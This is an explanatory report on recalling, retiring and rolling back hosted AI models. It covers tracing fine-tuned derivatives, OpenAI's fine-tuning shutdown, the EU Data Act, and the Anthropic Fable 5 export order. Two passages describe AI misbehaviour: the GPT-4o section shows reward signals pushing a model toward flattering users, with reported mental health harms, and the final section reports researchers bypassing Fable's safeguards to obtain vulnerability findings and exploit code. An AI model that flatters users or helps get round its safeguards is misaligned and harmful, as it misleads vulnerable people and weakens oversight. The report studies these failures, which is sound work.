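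Real rates can be much higher. When Chen and colleagues copied adapters between the two Qwen3-4B versions, the new models got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates of more than 60% in some updates, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. Many of the flips were in summarization, partly because even a slight drop in a summary's score can count as a flip. Training an additional adapter for compatibility with the old model reduced the rate and kept most of the improvement.

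The 2026 paper's tests found no universal signal for predicting which answers will flip, so a host can't just warn the insurer about the claims most at risk. The insurer has to run its own past claims through both models and review the answers that differ. It should also check the reference decisions it treats as correct, because if they came from biased adjusters, a fairer model will appear to have regressed.

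### Finding every affected derivative

To find affected models trained on its own servers, the host can start with its job records. Each record should name the starting model, the training file and the resulting model. The host lists every job that started from the faulty base, then every job that started from one of the resulting models, and continues until it finds no more. Repeating the search finds fine-tunes of fine-tunes, such as a fraud model that the insurer trained from its claims model. If the host deletes the claims model's record along with the model, the remaining records no longer link the fraud model to the faulty base.

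Distillation is harder to trace. OpenAI's guide suggests collecting good answers from a large model such as GPT-4.1 and using them to train a smaller one such as GPT-4.1 mini. The job record then lists the small model as the base, even though the behavior came from the large one. The host could compare the training file with the large model's stored answers, but OpenAI keeps those for only 30 days by default. Hosts should therefore ask customers where their training answers came from and keep the reply with the job record.

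Records are worse for models trained elsewhere, which matters to any host that accepts customers' own weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, document no parent. Researchers have developed several tests for models with no documented parent.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another using only the ability to send prompts. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect with unrelated models in the same way, and infers descent only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the others. Across more than 600 models,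 with 3,000 prompts each, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives. At that rate, a host with 1,000 affected derivatives could expect to miss 100 to 200 of them. Accuracy also depends on the choice of comparison models. With only four, picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct.

Tests that examine the weights make fewer mistakes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's internal units, which is random at the start of training and largely unchanged by fine-tuning. Two independently trained models are therefore unlikely to share the same order. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models, including one model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens. Someone can defeat the test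 by deliberately shuffling the units, so the paper also presents a version that realigns them first, but that version does not give exact error probabilities.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It identified the correct parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, though with so few comparisons the actual false-alarm rate could still be close to 3%. If the user supplies a list of likely parents, the tool can also estimate the proportion of each in a blended model. It found no match for a model whose maker had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48.

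Neither weight test can detect distillation, because a distilled model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead measure how much more probable a teacher's answers have become to the suspect model than they were to an earlier version of it. When they knew one of the candidates was the teacher, they picked the right one almost every time. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder, with 82.9% accuracy when they had calibrated the test on the same teachers and 60.5% when the teacher was new. The test detected only one of seven models distilled from a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

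A provider can prepare for this by watermarking, which means slightly biasing a model's word choices in a pattern the provider can detect later. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the watermark carried over to models distilled from the watermarked one. The detector flagged 79% to 81% of their texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from similar models that weren't distilled from a watermarked model. But *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that such measures can't help with answers collected before the measures were in place.

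In a recall, finding the fault may matter more than proving that a model descends from the faulty one. A distilled model may not have learned the fault if the answers it was trained on never showed it. Where the records are unclear, the host can use lineage tests to decide which models to examine first, then test those models directly for the fault.

### Correcting a model while keeping it stable

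None of these repairs removes the conflict that Reuel and colleagues describe between correcting a model and keeping it stable. Customers and researchers want a model to stay the same so that their software keeps working and others can reproduce their results. Shutting down a faulty model or changing its weights takes that stability away. The survey called for technical work on less disruptive corrections, and for ways to protect dependent services when a shutdown is necessary.

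Part of repairing a customized model is keeping the customer's adaptation when the base model changes, and researchers have made progress on this. Lin and colleagues showed that an adaptation can sometimes be moved to a new base without retraining, and Chen and colleagues showed that a new model can learn from the old one without the original labels. Xu and colleagues treat compatibility as the provider's responsibility and measure the time from a base update until each adapter is good enough to use again. A host could set a repair target for that time. But these studies mainly measure how well the new model does its task. Researchers have largely not tested whether a safety correction survives the move, which matters more for a recall.

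Naming the repaired version is also difficult. Customers can choose a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because they expect it not to change. Repairing the model under the same name breaks that expectation, but releasing the repair under a new name leaves the faulty model running until customers switch. For a moderate fault, the host could run both for a few weeks, let customers compare them on their own cases, and then shut down the old one. This means keeping two bases in memory and accepting some further harm. For a fault that could seriously injure someone, a few weeks would be too long, and the host would have to switch customers to the repaired model or a fallback before they had finished testing it.

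## OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning and what its customers could keep

In 2026 OpenAI began closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models and set dates for switching off the models they had already made. It announced no fault in those models, so this was a retirement rather than a recall. Customers had months of warning but still faced much of the work a recall would cause.

### The closure step by step

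On April 22, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that fine-tuned versions of six models would stop working on October 23. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older text models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI explained on its *Deprecations* page that it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. Most of the base models were due to stop on the same day. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off versions of GPT-4 and o1 as planned.

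On May 7 OpenAI closed training to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also shut out any organization that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers were originally allowed to start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI still gave that date on November 18, but it has since moved the cutoff up to December 15, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a post on a small technology blog.

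The largest change came on October 14, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on January 14, 2027, together with their fine-tuned versions. In July, a developer had listed the models that would outlast the shutdowns announced by then, in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The list marked only four as open to fine-tuning, one from each of these families. By that list, the October announcement left customers no OpenAI base model to retrain on, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reached the same conclusion that month.

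The two deadlines leave customers little time to use models trained in the last months before fine-tuning closes. A customer that trains a model on December 15 can use it for 30 days. A customer that lost a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano in October and retrained on GPT-4.1 mini, the obvious choice at the time, has to move again less than three months later.

One benefit of the short interval is that most fine-tuned models should stay in service for only about a month after OpenAI's end-of-training safety checks stop.

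### Notice periods and the word "deprecated"

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialized variants, such as coding versions. It may retire preview models with much less notice, such as two weeks. The six models on the April list got six months and a day. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o got three months, half the promised minimum. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 the full six months. Digital Matters noted that the October 14 announcement gave no reason for the short notice.

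All of these minimums have an exception for safety or compliance concerns. In August, OpenAI added that in such a case it would give "as much notice as reasonably possible". By November 18, it had removed that sentence but kept the exception. A customer facing a recall therefore has no published promise of any notice, though its own contract may promise some.

OpenAI may have used the exception for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, or it may have given less than its own minimum notice without one. Customers have no way to know. If OpenAI had a safety concern about GPT-4.1, the insurer should review the claims already decided using its model, whereas if OpenAI wanted the computing power for something else, the insurer only needs a new model. A host that cuts its notice short should therefore state the reason.

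OpenAI also used the word "deprecated" in two ways. In August, it defined a model as deprecated from the moment it announced the model's retirement. Later on the same page, it wrote that customers could keep running fine-tuned models until their base model was deprecated. Under the first definition, every fine-tuned GPT-4 model should have stopped running on April 22, the day of the announcement. OpenAI meant the date in the page's tables, which was October 23.

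A third statement suggested the opposite. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that two entries from 2023, about earlier retirements, still contained the statement that fine-tuned models "are not affected by this deprecation". A customer who searched the page for "fine-tuned" could easily have found one of these entries first and stopped worrying.

In November, OpenAI cleared up some of this by listing three states for a model: active, deprecated (still usable, with a retirement announced) and shut down. It also said explicitly that fine-tuned models follow the shutdown dates of their base models. The sentence tying fine-tuned models to a "deprecated" base was still there on November 18. Later that month, OpenAI said customers could run each model "until OpenAI retires its underlying base model", as quoted by Digital Matters.

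Even the rule that a fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model had exceptions. OpenAI scheduled the babbage-002 and davinci-002 base models to shut down on September 28 and their fine-tuned versions on October 23. That delay does no harm in a retirement, but in a recall for a fault in the base model, it would leave fine-tuned versions that probably share the fault in service for another 25 days.

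OpenAI emails notice to customers who are actively using a model and publishes a shutdown date that customers' software can look up. The insurer could have its claims system check for a date every night and alert a person when one appears. A host could add a second field for known faults, which would reach customers even if their email notice went to an employee who had left.

### Hosting after retirement at Microsoft and Databricks

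Microsoft keeps fine-tuned OpenAI models running for longer. Its dates for GPT-4o come from *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. Its date for GPT-4.1 is as of June 2026.

| Fine-tuned model | Stops at OpenAI | Stops at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | January 14, 2027 | March 31, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |
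| GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | A year after Microsoft ends training on it |
| GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | A year after Microsoft ends training on them |

In the same post, davevoutila invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data to Microsoft and fine-tune there with their existing code. To fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they had to become Microsoft customers by March 31, 2026, three weeks before OpenAI announced its first shutdown. Microsoft planned to end training for GPT-4.1 when it retired the base model, which the June schedule set for October 14, 2026, the same day that OpenAI gave notice. If Microsoft kept to that schedule, an OpenAI customer that started looking for a new host on the day of the announcement was too late.

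Databricks, a data and AI company, hosts and fine-tunes open models such as Meta's Llama. Under its *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, Databricks gives customers three months' notice before retiring a model. During that time, they can switch to a recommended replacement or pay for reserved computing capacity to keep using the old model after its retirement date. OpenAI offers something similar "in some cases" to customers who contact its sales team, but doesn't say whether fine-tuned models qualify.

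Reserved capacity reduces the harm from retiring a model but makes a later recall harder. A model that has officially shut down may still be running for a few customers, probably those who depend on it most. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the end of requests "through the standard API", so access by other means could continue. The host needs a list of customers who still have access, because its public catalog would indicate that the model no longer exists.

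When Databricks updates certain shared models, the address stays the same, but the identifier returned with each answer changes to include the date of the update. Customers' software keeps working, and those who log the identifier can later tell which version produced a given answer. If Databricks found a fault in one update, they could use their logs to find the affected answers. The insurer should record the same information with every claim, whichever host it uses.

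A customer thinking of moving to Amazon or Google should find out, before uploading a training file, how much notice it would get, whether customized models outlast their base models, and whether it can pay to keep one running.

### What lock-in consists of

Lock-in is the difficulty that keeps a customer from moving to another model or provider. For hosted fine-tuned models, it has four main parts, some of which a customer can reduce in advance.

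OpenAI keeps the weights of fine-tuned models. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted if the base model were shut down. Another developer replied that shutting down the base model also shuts down the fine-tuned model, and expected six months' notice, but customers got three.

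Without the weights, the insurer also can't run new tests on the model. If a regulator asks in 2028 whether the model treated certain neighborhoods unfairly in 2026, the insurer could study its stored decisions, but it couldn't change the address on an old claim and rerun it to see whether the payment changed. It should run such tests before January 14 and keep the results. OpenAI may still have the weights after that date, since ending access doesn't require deleting them, but the insurer can't count on OpenAI to run the tests for it.

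Training data is the easiest part to keep. The customer wrote or collected the examples and uploaded a copy, so unless it has deleted its own copy, it can reuse them with any host that offers fine-tuning. A customer without the file could use distillation, as Chen and colleagues did, but only while the old model is running and if its contract allows this.

The third part is retesting, which OpenAI made slightly harder by scheduling its evaluation platform, where customers could store and run tests, to close on November 30, 2026, six weeks before the GPT-4.1 shutdown. It also planned to shut down its store of reusable prompts that day, so customers who kept their only copy of a model's system message there had to move it into their own code before then.

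The amount of retesting depends on the task. The insurer might run 1,000 past claims through both models and find they disagree on 80. An adjuster could review those in about 13 hours, at ten minutes each. A hospital would need doctors to do the review and might need a regulator's approval afterward. Batista also advises testing answer format, calls to other software and error handling, because a new model can change any of these.

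The insurer can do the comparison only if it has the old model's answers, so it should save them now, even if it hasn't yet chosen a replacement.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that end in January, but it can't be fine-tuned, which for some customers is the hardest problem to overcome. Digital Matters reports that Luna costs less per token than any of the four, but that it reasons before answering by default, which can raise the total cost, slow responses and break older code that calls other software.

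Customers can put examples in the prompt instead of training on them. If the insurer has 300 labeled claims of about 200 tokens each, including them all would add about 60,000 tokens to every request. It could instead use retrieval, which searches for the most relevant documents and adds only those to the prompt. Ten similar claims would add about 2,000 tokens. This may work well for sorting claims, where a few similar past claims contain most of the information the model needs.

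Prompts and retrieval work less well as a substitute for fine-tuning when the training taught a way of responding rather than facts. In the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that prompts and retrieval aren't enough for a consistent personality. In *Clarification needed*, another developer, who runs a high-volume classification product on GPT-5 mini without fine-tuning, worried that the suggested replacement could significantly raise costs. These are individual posts, and people with problems are more likely to post. Neither developer published test results.

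Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, doubts that many developers will miss the service. In an article by the software company Tessl, Voss calls the closure a "strong signal" that the average AI engineer doesn't want to fine-tune. On this view, most teams now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model, while a few specialized companies do more training than ever. Voss may well be right about the average engineer, but the customers who lose models in January are unusual, because OpenAI had already shut out those who had never fine-tuned and those who had stopped using their models. Those still training in the fall had probably found that a prompt wasn't enough.

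A replacement can also be short-lived. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano to customers about to lose a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. On October 1 it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano on April 1, 2027. A customer that switched on the October 23 deadline would have 160 days before it had to switch again. Retesting is therefore closer to a recurring expense than a one-time one, and a customer that automates its tests will save money each time.

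The same preparation would help in a recall. A customer could lose a model overnight and keep working if it had its own copy of the training data, a saved set of the old model's answers and a replacement that had already passed its tests. OpenAI's customers had three months, which was enough time to prepare if they started promptly, but in a recall they would need to have prepared beforehand.

### The EU Data Act and fine-tuned weights

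Since September 12, 2025, the EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, has given European customers of cloud services a right to move to another provider and take certain things with them. The Act defines these services broadly enough that a hosted AI model probably counts as one.

Under the Act as adopted, a provider's contract can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move, and afterward the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge no more than their costs for a switch, and nothing from January 12, 2027.

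Together, these periods are almost as long as OpenAI's notice. If, on October 14, the day OpenAI announced the shutdown, the insurer had asked to switch, its two months' notice would have run until December 14 and the 30-day move until January 13, one day before its model stops. A customer that waited even a week would still have been moving when the model shut down, unless its contract set shorter periods. The customer could argue that OpenAI had to keep the model running until the move was finished, but the Act doesn't settle whether that duty covers a particular model or only the service as a whole.

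Two definitions determine what the customer may take, and neither mentions model weights. "Exportable data" means the input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use of the service directly or indirectly generated or helped to generate. It excludes anything protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. "Digital assets" are items, such as applications, that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider.

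The training file and the prompts the insurer sent are clearly input data, and the model's answers are output data. The insurer could take the training file, along with any prompts and answers the host still has.

The weights are harder to classify. They probably aren't a digital asset, because the insurer's right to use them normally comes from the contract it is leaving. They could be exportable data, since the insurer's use of the service helped to generate them. The provider would reply that they are its trade secret, and the strength of that reply depends on the fine-tuning method. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 contains nearly everything OpenAI knows about building GPT-4.1, so a court would be unlikely to make OpenAI hand it over. An adapter contains only the small set of numbers added by training on the insurer's claims. OpenAI could still argue that an adapter reveals something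 about the structure of the base model, such as the size of its matrices, but this is a much weaker trade-secret argument.

A customer who won that argument could make only limited use of the adapter, because it can't run without its base model and the customer would have no copy of the base. The provider has to export data in a common machine-readable format, but for a service like this one it doesn't have to make sure the data works at the new host. If the base were an open model such as Llama, the customer could download it and run both itself. For GPT-4.1, the obvious destination would be Microsoft, which hosts the same base model and plans to run fine-tuned versions until October 2027. But Microsoft would have to agree to accept an adapter that OpenAI had trained, and its February invitation covered only training data.

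## OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began rolling it back three days after the update had reached everyone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two postmortems, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. None of them had to retrain or move anything. Several conditions made the rollback that easy, and customized models rarely meet them all.

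### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o's personality since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it trained the model on good example answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In its second postmortem, OpenAI said the April update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

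An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever user ratings have more than a third of the weight. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

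The new version did well on automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a new version had to pass before launch. The A/B test was a poor substitute because both it and the training used users' approval as the measure of success, and users often approve of flattery.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI also said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a less favorable account. Employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found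 the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific warning, and a better automated test might not have been enough to stop the launch.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

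Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, published both versions. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt, but OpenAI later said that the phrase about vibes wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was only a temporary workaround. If the company had stopped at its first diagnosis, it would have kept using the faulty weights with a better prompt.

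The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI finished it for free users first. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that paid users would follow, "hopefully later today", according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It caught its next bad update, a version of o4-mini, without a public outcry. It rolled that version back on June 6, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Such monitoring might still have missed HH, since flattery usually doesn't break content rules.

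### The version OpenAI went back to

A rollback restores the earlier version's faults along with its strengths. OpenAI restored a late-March version, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates had covered GG too. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

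After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether its reporter was a god. The chatbot replied that no evidence supports any human being a literal deity. One sensible answer doesn't establish much, and OpenAI's problem extended beyond the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't link each case to a version, so we can't use these numbers to measure how much harm GG, the restored version, did after its return.

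OpenAI had no sycophancy test ready that weekend, so it could establish that users had complained less about the old version, GG, but not that GG was safe. A host planning a rollback should therefore test the old version for the same fault before switching back to it.

### Moving names and fixed snapshots

OpenAI could switch everyone back to the previous version because it still had that version's weights and controlled which version the name "GPT-4o" referred to in ChatGPT. The update was also only a few days old, so hardly anyone had built anything on it.

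A dated snapshot is fixed, but a provider can point an undated name to a newer version at any time. In spring 2025, developers could use either. The name chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version in ChatGPT. OpenAI could also change which version gpt-4o pointed to, but at the time it was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*.

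The April update didn't affect developers who had chosen a fixed snapshot, because the newest one, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, was five months older. It didn't affect customers' fine-tuned models either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, the developer page for chatgpt-4o-latest, lists fine-tuning as "not supported", so customers couldn't have fine-tuned the updated model.

It is less clear whether developers who used chatgpt-4o-latest received HH and then GG. The Decoder reported during the episode that the name still pointed to ChatGPT's most recent model, which suggests that they did. However, OpenAI's release note for HH doesn't mention developers, whereas OpenAI said in its March note that GG was available to them under that name. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers doesn't mention HH or the rollback either, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the March change. If these developers did receive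 HH, Sunday's fix probably didn't help them, because they write their own system messages instead of using ChatGPT's.

Even an update that nobody considers faulty can break a customer's software. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to prompts asking it to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June, which matters to customers whose software reads the answers automatically.

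A provider can change which version of a model a name points to and still let customers use the earlier version. In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the name of its voice model gpt-realtime-mini to a December snapshot and told developers which dated name to use if they needed the October one. Customers could switch back by editing one line of code. OpenAI doesn't offer this option for chat-latest, which now follows the version in ChatGPT. It changed the model behind that name in June, August and October 2026, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists no dated versions. OpenAI recommends other models for products already in service.

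Choosing a snapshot may not protect a customer from changes to the software around the model. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the software that prepares images for two GPT-6 models and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. An insurer's results on photographs of dented doors, for example, could have changed even though the model's weights stayed the same.

### Derivatives with no earlier safe version

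The insurer's claims model has fixed weights, like a snapshot. If the insurer had fine-tuned it from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI now discovered that this version had always accepted confident claimants' statements too readily, every checkpoint of the claims model would have the same fault.

OpenAI could move the insurer's fine-tuning to an older base model that doesn't have the fault, but nobody has tested that combination. GG, by contrast, had been used in ChatGPT for about a month before HH replaced it, so OpenAI knew roughly what to expect when it restored GG.

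The nearest equivalent for the insurer would be an older claims model built on a different base, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The insurer would have had to keep that model working, and OpenAI's October 2026 shutdown would have removed it anyway. Without an older model, the insurer needs a repaired model or a fallback.

The insurer has better prospects if the fault came from its own latest round of fine-tuning, because it may still have last year's claims model, trained on better examples. Microsoft lets customers choose the deployment name, so the insurer could deploy the older model there under the same name and leave its claims software unchanged. It should keep the older model until the new one has handled a few months of real claims.

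### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, this time over the loss of a model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted over nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so these percentages describe the protesters, not ChatGPT users in general. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a campaign about users' rights. That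 seems plausible, but the study measured which kinds of language appeared together in posts, and this can't establish the cause.

OpenAI reversed its decision within days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts Altman's announcement that GPT-4o would return for paying users. Like the April rollback, the reversal was quick because OpenAI still had the weights, but it was harder to justify on safety grounds than the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

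OpenAI then restricted GPT-4o without removing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The switching targeted the conversations in which GPT-4o was probably most dangerous and left it available for creative work. A business would need to know about such switching, because its tests of the chosen model wouldn't cover the substitute.

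OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability people had asked for. It also said that retiring older models would let it focus on the ones most people used.

The 0.1% figure makes the retirement look less disruptive than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI had itself reduced GPT-4o's use by making another model the default and bringing GPT-4o back only for paying users. A host deciding whether to withdraw a model should also consider what the remaining users do with it, since those who seek out an old model may depend on it most. Wu analyzed 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concludes that a newer version isn't necessarily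 an effective replacement for the people using the old one, though the posts come only from people who joined the campaign.

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. That May, it announced two more retirements, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

The February retirement applied only to ChatGPT, but four days later OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, through which developers accessed the same model. In March 2025, OpenAI had promised to release GG's improvements as a dated snapshot "in the coming weeks", but according to Wu, it still hadn't done so by August 2026. Developers therefore have no fixed version of the GPT-4o that people campaigned to keep, although OpenAI's customers can run derivatives of older GPT-4o snapshots until January 14, 2027.

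## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models three days after their release. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Anthropic had no choice over the timing, unlike OpenAI when it rolled back and retired GPT-4o.

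### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in the Project Glasswing program, for defending computer systems.

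On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national could use either model, in the US or abroad. Fortune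 (2026) reports that Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations, which Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos returned before Fable despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible" but gave no date.

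### Why every user lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the US, including those who worked for Anthropic, so checking users' locations wouldn't have been enough.

Business customers are especially hard to screen. When the insurer's software calls a model, the provider can see the insurer's key but not which adjuster will read the answer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that foreign employees' indirect use of a restricted model, through a company's internal tools, could also count as an export. If 5% of office workers were foreign nationals, a customer with 20 people using the model would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and a customer with 100 would have a chance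 of more than 99%. Cutting off every customer that employed a foreign national would have excluded nearly all large businesses.

The June 26 letter avoided this problem by approving organizations together with their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then needed to know only which organization a request came from. O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed this kind of approved-customer list in 2023, and a provider could prepare one in advance. But this list took two weeks to arrive and did not help Fable's ordinary customers.

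The order was also a poor match for the alleged fault. If the bypass was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. With such a check, it could have complied in full while still offering the unfixed model to US citizens and permanent residents. The order makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, though Anthropic says it already prohibited use of its products from within China.

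### The dispute over the fault

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that mattered. The researchers' prompts led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The government's case rested partly on the power of Mythos, the model underlying Fable. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a hole in Fable's safeguards is more worrying than the same hole in a weaker model's, even if the first people to find it gained little from it.

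Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

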